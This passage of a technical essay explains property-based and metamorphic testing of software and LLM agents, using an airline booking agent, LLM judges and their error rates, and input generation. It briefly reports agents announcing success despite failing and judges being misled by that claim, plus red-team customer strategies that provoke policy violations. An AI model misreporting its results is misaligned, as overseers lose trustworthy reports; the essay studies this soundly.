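Randomness causes another kind of false alarm. Suppose the agent completes the cancellation 90% of the time with either wording. Two independent runs will then disagree with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18%, even though the wording makes no difference. The tester should therefore compare success rates. With 50 runs of each wording, chance will often produce a gap of several percentage points, and only a gap of more than about 12 points is good evidence that the wording matters.

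Other relations require the output to change. If the follow-up sends Chen Jackson's message from mia_li_3668's account, the agent must refuse. An agent that refuses everybody satisfies the paraphrase relation but fails this one, because it refuses both times.

This way of testing language software became widely known through CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. CheckList was for models that did tasks such as judging whether a tweet is positive or negative, and it had three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, much like a set of fixed scenarios. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the name of a city in the tweet, and requires the same answer. A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet addressed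 to an airline should not make the model rate it as more positive. Invariance and directional tests are both metamorphic relations.

A tester can also compare the system with a second program that does the same job. De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026), in *Property-based testing in Python*, classified a random sample of 367 property-based tests from open-source projects and found that this kind was the most common, at 30%. Another 17% checked that an operation left something unchanged, such as the length of a list, and 14% checked that an operation followed by its inverse gave back the original value. The two raters agreed only moderately before discussing their differences, so these shares are approximate.

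For the airline, the second program could be a short function that checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation. It would return true for an unflown trip if the ticket is business class, the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. The tester can then generate thousands of bookings and compare the function's result with the agent's action for each one. Unlike the ownership rule, this comparison also catches an agent that wrongly refuses to cancel. It misses an error when the function and the agent apply the policy wrongly in the same way, which is more likely if a language model wrote the function from the same policy text.

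### Where properties come from, and how they go wrong

Tool definitions supply most argument rules, and the system prompt, which contains the airline's policy, supplies most order rules and limits. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, had a language model collect such rules with a tool called AgentPex. They told the model to take only rules stated outright in the material, and for the airline it found 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the order of its actions. This restriction reduces the risk of invented rules but would leave out the ownership property, which the airline's policy never states. That property comes from domain knowledge, since airline staff know that strangers may not cancel each other's trips.

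For ordinary code, properties also come from documentation, function names and the way other code calls a function. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 read 100 Python packages, propose properties, test them and report apparent bugs. The agent produced 984 reports at about $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and concluded that 28 (56%) described real bugs, 16 of which they would have reported to the packages' maintainers.

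With a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the share of real bugs runs from 42% to 70%. The true share among all 984 reports is probably lower than 56%, because the researchers drew the sample from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest. They also agreed rather poorly before discussing their differences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two specialists often disagree about whether a failed property is a bug, checking the property is not enough to decide. A stricter scoring scheme helped, and 18 of the 21 reports with a perfect score were real bugs.

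A property that is too weak accepts wrong outputs. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, an article on the same project, Maaz and colleagues use the example of a sorting function, which they test by checking that each element of the output is no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list would pass. The instructions for their agent suggest another property, that the output contains the same set of values as the input. But a set ignores repetition, so a function that turns 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2 would pass both checks. If the test also required the same length, 1, 2, 2 would still pass. The correct property is that the output is in order and contains every value exactly as often as the input does.

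A tester can find such gaps by feeding the check a few obviously wrong outputs, such as an empty list or a run in which the agent ignores the customer. Mistakes in the test code can also make a property too weak. One of the agent's tests passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent noticed and removed that code, the test failed and exposed a bug.

If a property is too strong, its test fails on behaviour that nobody promised to avoid. The agent reported that LookupDict, a class in the requests library built on Python's dictionary type, does not behave like a dictionary, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never meant to. The agent also assumed that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. It does not always do so for the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that this was intended, though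 they agreed that it was confusing.

For the airline, the property "the agent never cancels an economy booking" would wrongly flag every economy cancellation made within 24 hours. AgentPex also predicts a plan for each task, and in one run it reported a violation because the agent had not looked up the bookings again after cancelling them. A second lookup may be good practice, but that step came from the predicted plan, not from a rule in the policy.

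A property that is too strong can still reveal a real bug. The agent tested whether a hash function, which turns data into a short code, gives different codes for different inputs. No function with codes of limited length can do that for all inputs, but the counterexample showed that this one gave every list the same code, which was a bug. The counterexample is therefore worth checking before deciding that the property was wrong.

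### Properties of a component that behaves randomly

Some properties allow no exceptions even when the component is random. The best-known bug in the Python study was in NumPy, a numerical computing library. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned a negative number, and a single negative number proves a fault. A claim that the draws average 3, however, needs a tolerance, because the average of any finite sample will differ a little from 3.

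For a system with a language model, the tester has to choose between three statements. As before, $s$ stands for the random choices in a run. The strictest statement is that the system never violates the property:

$$\forall x,\ \forall s:\ P(x, f(x,s)).$$

A weaker one allows violations on every input, but with a probability of at most $\delta$:

$$\forall x:\ \Pr_s\big[\neg P(x, f(x,s))\big] \le \delta.$$

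The weakest limits only the average rate over inputs drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, s}\big[\neg P(x, f(x,s))\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

If the violation rate is at most 1% on every input, the average is at most 1% over any distribution of inputs. An average of 1% does not guarantee that limit on each input. For example, an agent that always fails on one kind of request and never on any other has an average violation rate of 1% if that kind makes up 1% of the traffic.

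"Never" is the right standard for ownership because a single breach harms someone who did nothing to cause it, and the airline can prevent breaches with a few lines of ordinary code.

A limit on the probability of failure for every input suits a service that each customer should be able to rely on. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses an entitled customer with a probability of at most 2%, whatever the wording. If the customer tries again and the attempts are independent, the probability of two wrong refusals is at most 1 in 2,500. An average rate of 2% gives no such assurance, because the same 2% of customers could be refused every time because of how they write. A per-input limit also holds when an attacker chooses the input most likely to cause a failure.

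An average rate is enough for faults whose harm adds up, such as unnecessary web searches or clumsy sentences. The airline pays the same for 1,000 extra searches whichever customers trigger them. But a rate is meaningless until the tester names the distribution of inputs it applies to. A rate of 0.5% among last month's customers is weak evidence of the rate during holiday traffic, and no evidence of the rate among thieves.

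The three statements also need different tests. One violation refutes "never". To test an average rate, the tester draws inputs from the distribution and runs each once. A per-input limit is harder to test because it takes many runs of the same input, and when many inputs are tested, some will show too many violations by chance. Suppose $\delta$ is 1%, and the tester runs 1,000 different inputs 20 times each. If every input is exactly at the limit, about 180 will show at least one violation, even though none exceeds the limit. If the tester flags only inputs with three or more violations, about one of the 1,000 will be flagged by chance. An input that fails half the time will almost certainly be flagged, but one that fails 10% of the time will be flagged in only about a third of cases. The tester can then rerun the flagged inputs and count only the new runs.

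### Code, similarity scores and language-model judges

Code is the best oracle for properties that depend only on data it can read directly. It gives the same verdict every time, uses almost no compute, and can output the record that explains its verdict. Mishra and colleagues wrote 20 policies for SkyAssist and could check 16 of them with code, including passenger limits, restricted destinations and the currency of quoted prices.

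A check written in code detects only what its author thought to describe. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule-based checker caught none of the faults in which an agent had called the wrong tool. A language model that examined the run step by step caught all of them, and one that judged only the outcome caught 34%.

Some testers compare free-text outputs using a similarity score. A program turns two texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, measures how close the lists are, and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold. LLMorph does this for relations that require two outputs to have the same meaning, and Terragni points out that the score then becomes part of the oracle. The score is unreliable when a single word changes the meaning. "I have cancelled reservation 4WQ150" and "I have not cancelled reservation 4WQ150" mean the opposite but differ by only one word,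 while "Done, your trip is off" means the same as the first sentence and shares almost no words with it. Raising the threshold accepts fewer contradictions but rejects more harmless rewordings. Tests of the airline agent can avoid this problem by comparing databases instead of text.

A language-model judge reads the output, or the whole trace, and decides whether it meets a rule written in ordinary language. It can recognise that "please cancel my Los Angeles flights" is a request to cancel 4WQ150, which a search for that code would miss. But the judge is also a learned component, so its decisions can be wrong too.

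A tester can limit the damage by giving the judge a smaller question. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "neural invariants", which are formal rules in which a language model decides one of the conditions. In the paper's example, code picks out every action an agent took and the reasoning step before it, and a model decides whether the two match. The airline's confirmation rule could be checked the same way. Code would find each database change, the agent's list of details and the customer's reply, and the judge would decide only whether the reply agrees to that change.

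This structure improved diagnosis in Bi and colleagues' tests but did not make it reliable. When they asked models directly which fault had caused a run to fail, the best one, GPT-5.1, was right about 18% of the time. Their structured method was right 28% to 54% of the time on a set of planted faults.

### How often judges are right

Measurements from 2026 range from near-human agreement to worse than guessing. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge and a person agreed on 96% of 941 decisions about agent runs, each on one item of a detailed checklist. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the person, so there was little room for improvement. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports 90% to 93% agreement between a GPT-5.6-Sol judge and human annotators who sorted factual answers into three classes.

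Mishra and colleagues got a very different result for the four SkyAssist policies that they had left to a judge. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases and agreed almost perfectly, but the judge matched them on only 39.6% of the cases. The judge did worst on the rule requiring explicit confirmation before a change, where every violation it reported was a false alarm. It was right in 18% of its reports that internal prices had been revealed to the customer, and in 65% of its reports that premium options had not been mentioned.

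How accurate judges are seems to depend largely on the kind of question they are asked. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 200 runs of coding agents. The judges agreed well on narrow matters, such as whether the agent had read a file, but had trouble deciding whether it had followed its instructions, which requires keeping track of every action in a long log. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on research agents, and the best scores were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for the quality of the final report.

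An agent's confident claim of success can also mislead judges. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs in $\tau^2$-bench in which the agent announced success although the database showed that it had failed. Five judges had to tell these runs from real successes. Advani measured the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, which is 50% for guessing. No judge exceeded 65% with any prompt tried, even when the prompt included the full task description. Hiding the agent's closing message gave the best result. The judges dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better, but comparing the databases would have classified every run correctly.

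Advani also compares the best judge with a simple classifier based on word counts, but the comparison is unfair to the judge. When each could flag a tenth of the runs, the judge found only 13% of the false successes and the classifier found 72%. The published precision figures imply that nearly half of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's test. Even a perfect judge could therefore have found only about 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of its runs.

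Sometimes the judge detects a fault, but the surrounding system doesn't classify it correctly or act on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a company's agent for ordering food and drink. Its judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer, used the brand's tone of voice, and personalised the service. Over 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the confirmation step. It had no category for such faults, so it marked 113 of them as tone-of-voice problems. None of them stopped a release, because the release check did not use the judge's scores.

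A judge may also give different verdicts on the same input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 comparisons ten times each, with its randomness setting at zero, and the verdict varied on ten of the 50. A majority vote reduces this noise. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it takes 11 judgments on average for the majority to match the verdict of 50 judgments with 95% probability. Voting does not correct a judge that is consistently wrong, as the SkyAssist judge was about confirmation.

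A search for counterexamples makes a judge's mistakes more damaging because it favors inputs that the judge will flag, even wrongly. Mishra and colleagues trained a model to play customers who provoke an agent into violating policies, and rewarded it partly for violations that the judge reported. During one training run, the judge's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, but a check written in code confirmed none of them. When the researchers rescored all results with code, the best trained models had provoked violations of 11 of the 20 policies instead of 12, and no ranking changed. The judge's errors therefore had little effect on the list of policies the agent could break, but they would have made a count of its violations unreliable.

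### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

A tester who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can use a simple formula to correct the total number of runs it flags. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable runs that it passes. Knowing only how often the judge is right overall is not enough, because when 2% of runs contain a violation, a judge that never flags anything is right 98% of the time.

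Let $\theta$ be the true rate of violations and $p$ the share of runs that the judge flags. The flagged runs consist of real violations that the judge caught and acceptable runs that it wrongly flagged, so

$$p = \mathrm{sens}\cdot\theta + (1-\mathrm{spec})(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \mathrm{spec} - 1}{\mathrm{sens} + \mathrm{spec} - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of the airline's runs. The true rate is then $(0.10 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 - 1)$, or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 runs, about 59 contain a violation. The judge flags 53 of those and 47 of the 941 acceptable runs, for a total of 100.

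The same judge becomes much less useful as violations become rarer:

| True rate of violations | Share of runs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 82% |
| 5.9% | 10% | 53% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.8% |

Errors of this size occur in practice. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used a Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge to find replies that had become unsafe because of an agent's stored memories. The judge flagged 161 of 855 cases. A human annotator confirmed 81 of those and found no others, so the judge's uncorrected rate was about twice the true rate.

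The correction depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the airline's judge flags 10% of runs and its specificity is 0.99, the true rate is 10.1%. If its specificity is 0.90, the true rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. When the judge flags fewer runs than its false-alarm rate predicts, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a classifier with a specificity of 0.968 and set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2%.

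The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In the airline example, suppose the judge flagged 100 of 1,000 runs, and the tester had measured it on 100 runs with violations and 100 without. The 95% interval for the true rate would run from 0 to about 10%. Most of this width comes from the uncertain specificity. If the tester measured the judge on 1,000 runs without violations instead of 100 and found the same specificity, the interval would shrink to roughly 3% to 9%.

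People could also spend that time labelling a random sample of the airline's runs directly. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for when adding a judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of run does so only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, and one that is right 99% of the time only if it is between about 1% and 99%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though at least one judge was on an easier benchmark. For rare violations, a judge is therefore more useful for finding runs that a person should read than for estimating a rate.

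The formula is unreliable when the judge is hardly better than chance, because sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. The formula also doesn't help when the judge flags nothing. The release check for the food-ordering agent passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate from a count of zero.

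Lee and colleagues also assume that the judge errs at the same rates on the labelled runs and on the runs it is used for. The share of violations may differ between the two sets, but violations must be equally easy to spot in both. This is plausible if both sets are random samples of the same agent's conversations, but not if the tester measures the judge on ordinary conversations and then uses it in a search for counterexamples, since the search will favour inputs that the judge gets wrong.

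## Generating inputs that could break a property

A property-based test draws an input from its generator, runs the system on it and checks the result with the oracle. It repeats this until a check fails or it reaches its limit, which is 100 inputs by default in Hypothesis. After a failure, the library looks for a smaller input that also fails, a step called shrinking.

For example, an airline's website might have a function that removes one passenger from a booking. The property is that all the other passengers stay, but the function matches passengers by surname alone. The generator produces a booking for Ana Kim, Raj Patel, Leo Kim and Mia Ito. The test removes Ana Kim, and Leo Kim disappears too. The library drops Raj Patel from the input and reruns the test. The test still fails, so the library keeps the shorter list and then drops Mia Ito in the same way. The test passes without Leo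 Kim, so the library puts him back. The tester gets a booking with two passengers who share a surname, which makes the bug easy to guess. Hypothesis also saves the failing input and tries it first on the next run.

Keles, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Property-Based Testing*, compare two ways of shrinking a failing input. QuickCheck cuts pieces out of the input itself. This can make the input invalid. For example, deleting lines from a valid C program can leave one whose behaviour the language standard doesn't define. Hypothesis instead simplifies the random choices behind the input and runs the generator again, so every new input still obeys the generator's rules. But simpler choices don't always give a smaller input. In 360 trials with a Racket library that works like Hypothesis, the input shrank in only 66 and grew in 68. A simple shrinker of the first type made inputs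 2.66 times smaller on average. The researchers regard this as an extreme case. Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos (2026), in *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)*, tested three Haskell libraries and found that QuickCheck's method was usually faster and produced counterexamples of competitive quality.

### Shrinking when the system behaves randomly

When a smaller input passes, the library treats the removed part as necessary for the failure. But a system with a language model may pass by chance. Suppose the airline agent cancels a stranger's booking in 30% of runs of a twelve-message conversation, and three of the messages are irrelevant. A single run without those three will pass 70% of the time, and when it does, the library will put them back.

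The opposite mistake is to settle on a shorter conversation that rarely fails. If the library tries 50 shorter conversations that each fail 2% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them fails, and the tester may end up with a counterexample that hardly ever reproduces.

According to Hypothesis' *Flaky failures*, the library raises an error when a failure doesn't recur on the same input. One of its own tests, in Debian's *test_flakiness.py*, confirms that it reruns such an input and doesn't try smaller ones. However, Hypothesis tolerates randomness inside a test as long as the generator's choices and the test's final result are repeatable. A tester can therefore have each test run the conversation 20 times and report a failure if at least three runs break the property. This rule detects a 30% failure rate 96% of the time and flags a 2% rate less than 1% of the time. Trying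 50 shorter conversations this way takes 1,000 runs.

The threshold of three applies only to shrinking. A single unauthorised cancellation refutes the ownership property, so the tester should keep the original trace even if no smaller conversation reproduces the failure.

### The chance of hitting a fault

Let $q$ be the share of generated inputs that trigger a fault. If the test draws $n$ inputs independently, the chance that at least one of them triggers it is

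$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

In the passenger example, a generator might produce bookings for two people and pick each surname from a list of 10,000. The two surnames then match in one booking out of 10,000 on average. A test with 100 inputs has about a 1% chance of finding the bug, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 inputs. If the tester shortens the list to ten surnames, without changing the function or the property, the chance of a match, $q$, rises to 1/10 and 29 inputs are enough.

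With an agent, an input that can trigger the fault may do so in only some runs. If it does so in 30% of them, the effective share is $0.3q$, and the number of inputs needed rises from 30,000 to about 100,000.

If $q$ is zero, no number of inputs will find the fault. A tester of the ownership property could easily write a generator that picks one of the airline's 500 users and then one of that user's reservations. Every simulated customer would then ask about their own trip, and the test could pass a million times without checking what the agent does when a customer asks about someone else's. If the generator picked the user and the reservation independently, 499 of every 500 customers would ask about someone else's trip. That would test ownership well but give almost no evidence about how the agent treats the rightful owner. A better generator would choose the user's own reservation about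 half the time.

Larger inputs can also make a fault harder to hit. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly different generators found faults planted in programs. One fault, in a data structure that keeps its keys in order, appeared only when two keys in the input were equal. The generator drew the keys for larger structures from a wider range, so equal keys became rarer as the inputs grew.

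### Filtering and constructing

Libraries come with generators for basic types such as numbers, text and lists, which are enough for testing a sorting function but not most systems with rules about their inputs. If a tester generates reservation codes as six random capital letters and digits, only about one code in 1.1 million will match one of the airline's 2,000 reservations. The agent will answer nearly every request by saying it can't find the reservation. A large share of inputs that the system rejects immediately is a sign of this problem.

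One remedy is to generate inputs freely and filter out the invalid ones. The other is to construct inputs that are valid from the start. Naziri and colleagues give an example from JAX, a library for building neural networks. One of its functions averages numbers over groups of devices, where every device must belong to exactly one group. A random list of groups will rarely satisfy this. The test's generator instead gives each device a random label and groups devices that share a label, which always produces valid groups.

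In the *Etna* experiments, hand-written generators that constructed valid inputs found the planted fault within a minute in all ten trials of every task. A simple generator, which relied on the test to discard invalid inputs, did not do so on 43 of 167 tasks. Generators can be difficult to write by hand, but some tools derive them from a formal statement of the precondition. For red-black trees, which have stricter rules than ordinary search trees, the derived generator failed on 10 tasks, while one based only on data types failed on 23.

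A filter can also hide faults. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of the PostgreSQL database that discards every query the server rejects. This removes invalid queries, but the test then can't detect when the server wrongly rejects a valid one. An airline test that discarded every conversation in which the agent refused to help would likewise miss wrongful refusals.

### Generating conversations

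A template is a sentence with gaps for the generator to fill. "Please cancel reservation ___ because ___", with 2,000 codes and ten reasons, gives 20,000 inputs, but they are all nearly the same message. If the agent makes mistakes when customers describe their trip instead of giving the code, none of the 20,000 inputs will trigger those mistakes. A tester can spot near-duplicates by counting how many different sequences of tool calls the inputs lead to.

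*TAI3* (2025) generates tests for agents by rephrasing requests while preserving what the user wants, though a careless rewording can change the meaning. Language models can also write whole test cases. In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), a model outlines unsafe ways an interaction could go, then turns each outline into a concrete test. The tests became more diverse when the researchers asked for workflows of different lengths.

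A customer's message doesn't by itself create the situation that a property is about. If a model writes the message from the text of a rule alone, it may refer to a reservation that doesn't exist or that the rule doesn't cover. The agent then behaves correctly and passes the test without having to follow the rule.

*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by preparing the database first. A language model splits a rule's precondition into separate conditions and translates each into a table, a field, an operator and a value. For example, "the order has been delivered" becomes "orders, status, =, delivered". Ordinary code checks that these fields exist and searches for a record that meets the conditions. If none exists, it alters a suitable record and checks the result. For an ownership test, AgenTest pairs the record with a different user and doesn't give the simulated customer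 the owner's private details. If it can't set up the precondition, it leaves the rule untested.

Forbidden cases take more care to generate when a rule has several exceptions. The airline permits a cancellation for any of four reasons, so a test for wrongful cancellations needs a booking to which none of them applies. If the generator only ensures that the ticket is economy class, it will sometimes produce a booking that can still be cancelled because the customer made it an hour ago.

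Quan and colleagues then vary how the customer behaves. They wrote 67 interaction strategies, such as agreeing to a change before the agent has listed the details, waiting to be asked before mentioning an item that exceeds a limit, or stating something false as if it were settled. AgenTest uses a strategy more often after it exposes a violation and less often after it repeatedly fails to. These strategies accounted for most of the bugs AgenTest found, since a customer who just makes the request and answers questions rarely triggers a mistake.

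A simulated customer can spoil a test by departing from its role. Quan and colleagues excluded some conversations from their run of IntellAgent, a competing tool, because the simulated customers had included their own reasoning in their messages, which revealed to the agent what the test was about. Because this can happen, testers should read a sample of traces even when every run has passed.

### Searching with feedback

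A generator can also use the results of earlier runs. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the tool records which parts of the program each input reaches. It keeps inputs that reach new code, makes small random changes to them and runs the program on the changed versions. This can find inputs that satisfy a strict precondition without a custom generator.

The results of feedback-guided search vary a lot between runs. On the hardest programs in the *Etna* experiments, it found roughly 30 of the planted faults in at least one of ten runs, but it found fewer than ten of them in all ten runs. The search sometimes gets stuck on an unproductive path, so several searches from different starting points are safer than one long search.

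Code coverage is a poor guide for testing the airline agent because the language model runs the same code on every request. A tester could use new sequences of tool calls as feedback instead. For the ownership property, the search could keep and vary conversations in which the agent looked up another user's reservation, even if it then refused to change the reservation.

### Agents that write the properties and generators

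In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues reported testing this approach on ten programs: two compilers, two databases, two deep-learning libraries, two system tools and two engines for running language models. They used the agent that Maaz and colleagues had built for Python packages, now running on Claude Opus 5. Where a test couldn't call a program directly from Python, the researchers supplied a small piece of code that started the program and returned its output. The agent wrote the properties, generators and oracles itself.

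The researchers filed 180 bug reports. Developers confirmed 109 and rejected three, and the other 68 were still awaiting an answer. Of the confirmed bugs, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the model's training data ended, and 65 were new. The rejection rate was low partly because a language model had discarded suspected false alarms and the researchers had read every remaining candidate before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 unscreened failures, only nine were real faults.

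Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, uncaught errors or programs that hung. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a test can detect only if it has some way to determine the right result. Most of the agent's tests used the documentation for this. For example, the manual for cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, explains how to schedule a job for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared it with the program's list of upcoming runs. For one such job, the program also listed a run at midnight on Monday.

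Naziri and colleagues then compared the agent's tests with fuzzers, tools that specialists had built to find crashes in particular kinds of program. Each tool ran for 12 hours. On the compilers GCC and Clang, the agent's tests reached 73% to 79% as many branches (the alternative paths at each decision in the code) as MetaMut, the fuzzer that reached the most code. MetaMut found 23 crashes, and the agent's tests found four different ones. On the database PostgreSQL, the agent's tests reached 85% as many branches as the fuzzer used there.

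This comparison favours the fuzzers, because they exercised each program as a whole, while the agent wrote tests for only 30 features per program. On PyTorch, where every tool tested the same 50 functions, the agent's tests reached the most code. The researchers suggest using a fuzzer to supply the inputs and a language model to supply documented properties to check.

An agent can also find a fault and then fail to cover it in its final test. While testing a PyTorch function, the agent reported a failure on calls that gave the function no dimensions to rearrange, but the generator in its final test no longer produced such calls. Anyone who kept the final test and ignored the report would have missed the bug.

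### What agents miss

Nobody knows how many bugs those ten programs contain, so the study can't show what share the agent found. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the share an agent finds by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Each bug made a library contradict its documentation but still pass its existing tests. An agent got credit for a bug if at least one of its tests failed with the bug present and passed with it removed.

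When told to write property-based tests, the agents found between 42% and 83% of the bugs, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at 83%, and the newer Opus 4.8 found 81%. The researchers had deliberately made the set of bugs difficult by dropping or redesigning problems that two of the models both solved completely in a trial. More recent models, such as the Opus 5 that Naziri and colleagues used, may do better.

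When Jing and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 only to write a test that fails, it found 39% of the bugs, because it usually stopped after exposing one. With fuller instructions it found 81%, and nearly all of that improvement came from telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation. A list of useful types of property added almost nothing for Opus 4.8, though it helped some weaker models.

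The researchers also examined a sample of the bugs that agents had missed while writing property-based tests. In 62% of these cases, the test missed the bug because its generator didn't produce the right inputs. Half of those tests filtered out the inputs that trigger the bug. In one case, the bug affected searches for a value already in a list, and the test discarded every such search. The other half drew inputs from the wrong range. One test chose a cache's expiry time from all whole numbers, so it had almost no chance of picking the exact second at which the bug appeared.

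Each test had 200 inputs. By the formula above, that gives an 87% chance of hitting a fault that affects one input in 100, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in 1,000. More inputs would help find some of the rarer faults, but not those triggered only by inputs that a filter had excluded.

Fixed examples found some of the bugs that properties missed. Sonnet 4.6's property-based tests found 86.8% of the bugs in at least two of three attempts. Under the open-ended instructions, it wrote only fixed-example tests, and adding these raised the figure to 95.1%.

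### When to stop

A tester whose runs have all passed has to decide whether more are worth the cost. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species they have yet to find from how often they have seen the known ones. For software, a "species" is a kind of behaviour. If $n$ runs have shown $f_1$ kinds of behaviour exactly once, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is roughly

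$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Alan Turing devised this estimate while working on the Enigma codes. The sample nearly missed the kinds that appear in it only once, so their number indicates how much it missed entirely.

For the airline agent, a tester could count each different sequence of tool calls as one kind. If 1,000 generated conversations produce 46 sequences, 12 of which occur exactly once, the chance that the next conversation produces a new sequence is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The tester can then expect to find one after about 83 more conversations, which cost about $8 at ten cents each. If only five sequences have occurred exactly once after 5,000 conversations, the estimate is 0.1%, and the tester can expect to spend about $100 to find the next new sequence. The tester might reasonably stop there and spend the money on a different generator.

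Böhme shows that if no run has broken the property, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next run will break it. Any violation the oracle can recognise would count as a new kind of behaviour, and the next run has only about a 1.2% chance of showing one. The bound of $3/n$ for runs without a failure is tighter here, at 0.3%, so the estimate is more useful for judging whether the generator is still producing new kinds of behaviour.

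The estimate applies only to inputs that the generator can produce, so it can be misleading. If all the simulated customers ask about their own bookings, the estimate can fall to zero even though the agent would cancel a stranger's trip for anyone who asked.

The estimate also depends on what the tester counts as a kind. If the tester distinguishes only "cancelled" from "not cancelled", both will occur more than once within a few runs, and the estimate will drop to zero. If the tester counts every different wording of the agent's reply, almost every run will be new, and the estimate will stay close to 100%.

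Böhme's method assumes that the same input always leads to the same kind of behaviour. He suggests treating random choices as part of the input, which works for the agent if every run uses a new conversation. If the tester instead runs 100 conversations ten times each, an unusual sequence that only one conversation causes may appear ten times. It then no longer counts as a kind of behaviour seen once, so the estimate will be too low.

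The chances of producing each kind must also stay about the same during testing, and a feedback-guided search changes them. Böhme ran a coverage-guided fuzzer on an image-processing library and used a related formula to forecast how much of the code it would reach. After ten minutes the fuzzer had reached 70.5%, and the forecast was 71.7% after fifteen. It actually reached 83.3%, because it had begun to concentrate on inputs that led to new code. Most of his other forecasts were within one percentage point, and he expects this bias to shrink as discoveries slow down. But a tester who stopped after ten minutes because little seemed left to find would have missed a large part of the program.

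## Which faults each kind of test finds in the same system

Several studies have run both kinds of test on the same system and counted the faults that each found. These counts are easy to misread because the two sets of tests may differ in their inputs, their oracles, and the amount of computing and human work they take, all at once. When a property-based test finds a fault that a fixed scenario missed, it may have done so only because it ran the program 100 times instead of once.

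### Ordinary code

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) compared the existing tests of 40 Python projects. It used mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and counts how many the tests detect. On average, a property-based test detected about 50 times as many planted faults as a unit test, a short check of one part of a program, usually with fixed inputs.

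That figure compares single tests. With Hypothesis's default of 100 inputs, a property-based test finds 50 times as many faults as a one-input unit test by running the code 100 times as often. Of the faults that property-based tests found, 76% appeared within the first 20 inputs. By then, a property-based test would have found about 38 times as many faults as a unit test, using 20 times as many inputs. The figure also doesn't show whether a project's property-based tests find more faults in total than its unit tests. In a project with one property-based test and 200 unit tests, the unit tests could easily find more.

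Property-based tests that looked for exceptions, checked that a collection contained an item, or checked the type of a result were over 19 times as effective as other property-based tests. These simple checks may work better on planted faults than on programmers' own mistakes. Changing one operator can easily make a program crash, while a programmer who has misread the specification may write code that runs without crashing but returns the wrong answer.

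Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) made a more even comparison on a much smaller scale in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 short Python programs with known faults. Property-based tests and fixed examples each exposed the fault in 11 programs. Both methods exposed the same nine faults, and each found two that the other missed, for a total of 13. Even if all four of those differences had favoured the same method, the result would not have been statistically significant.

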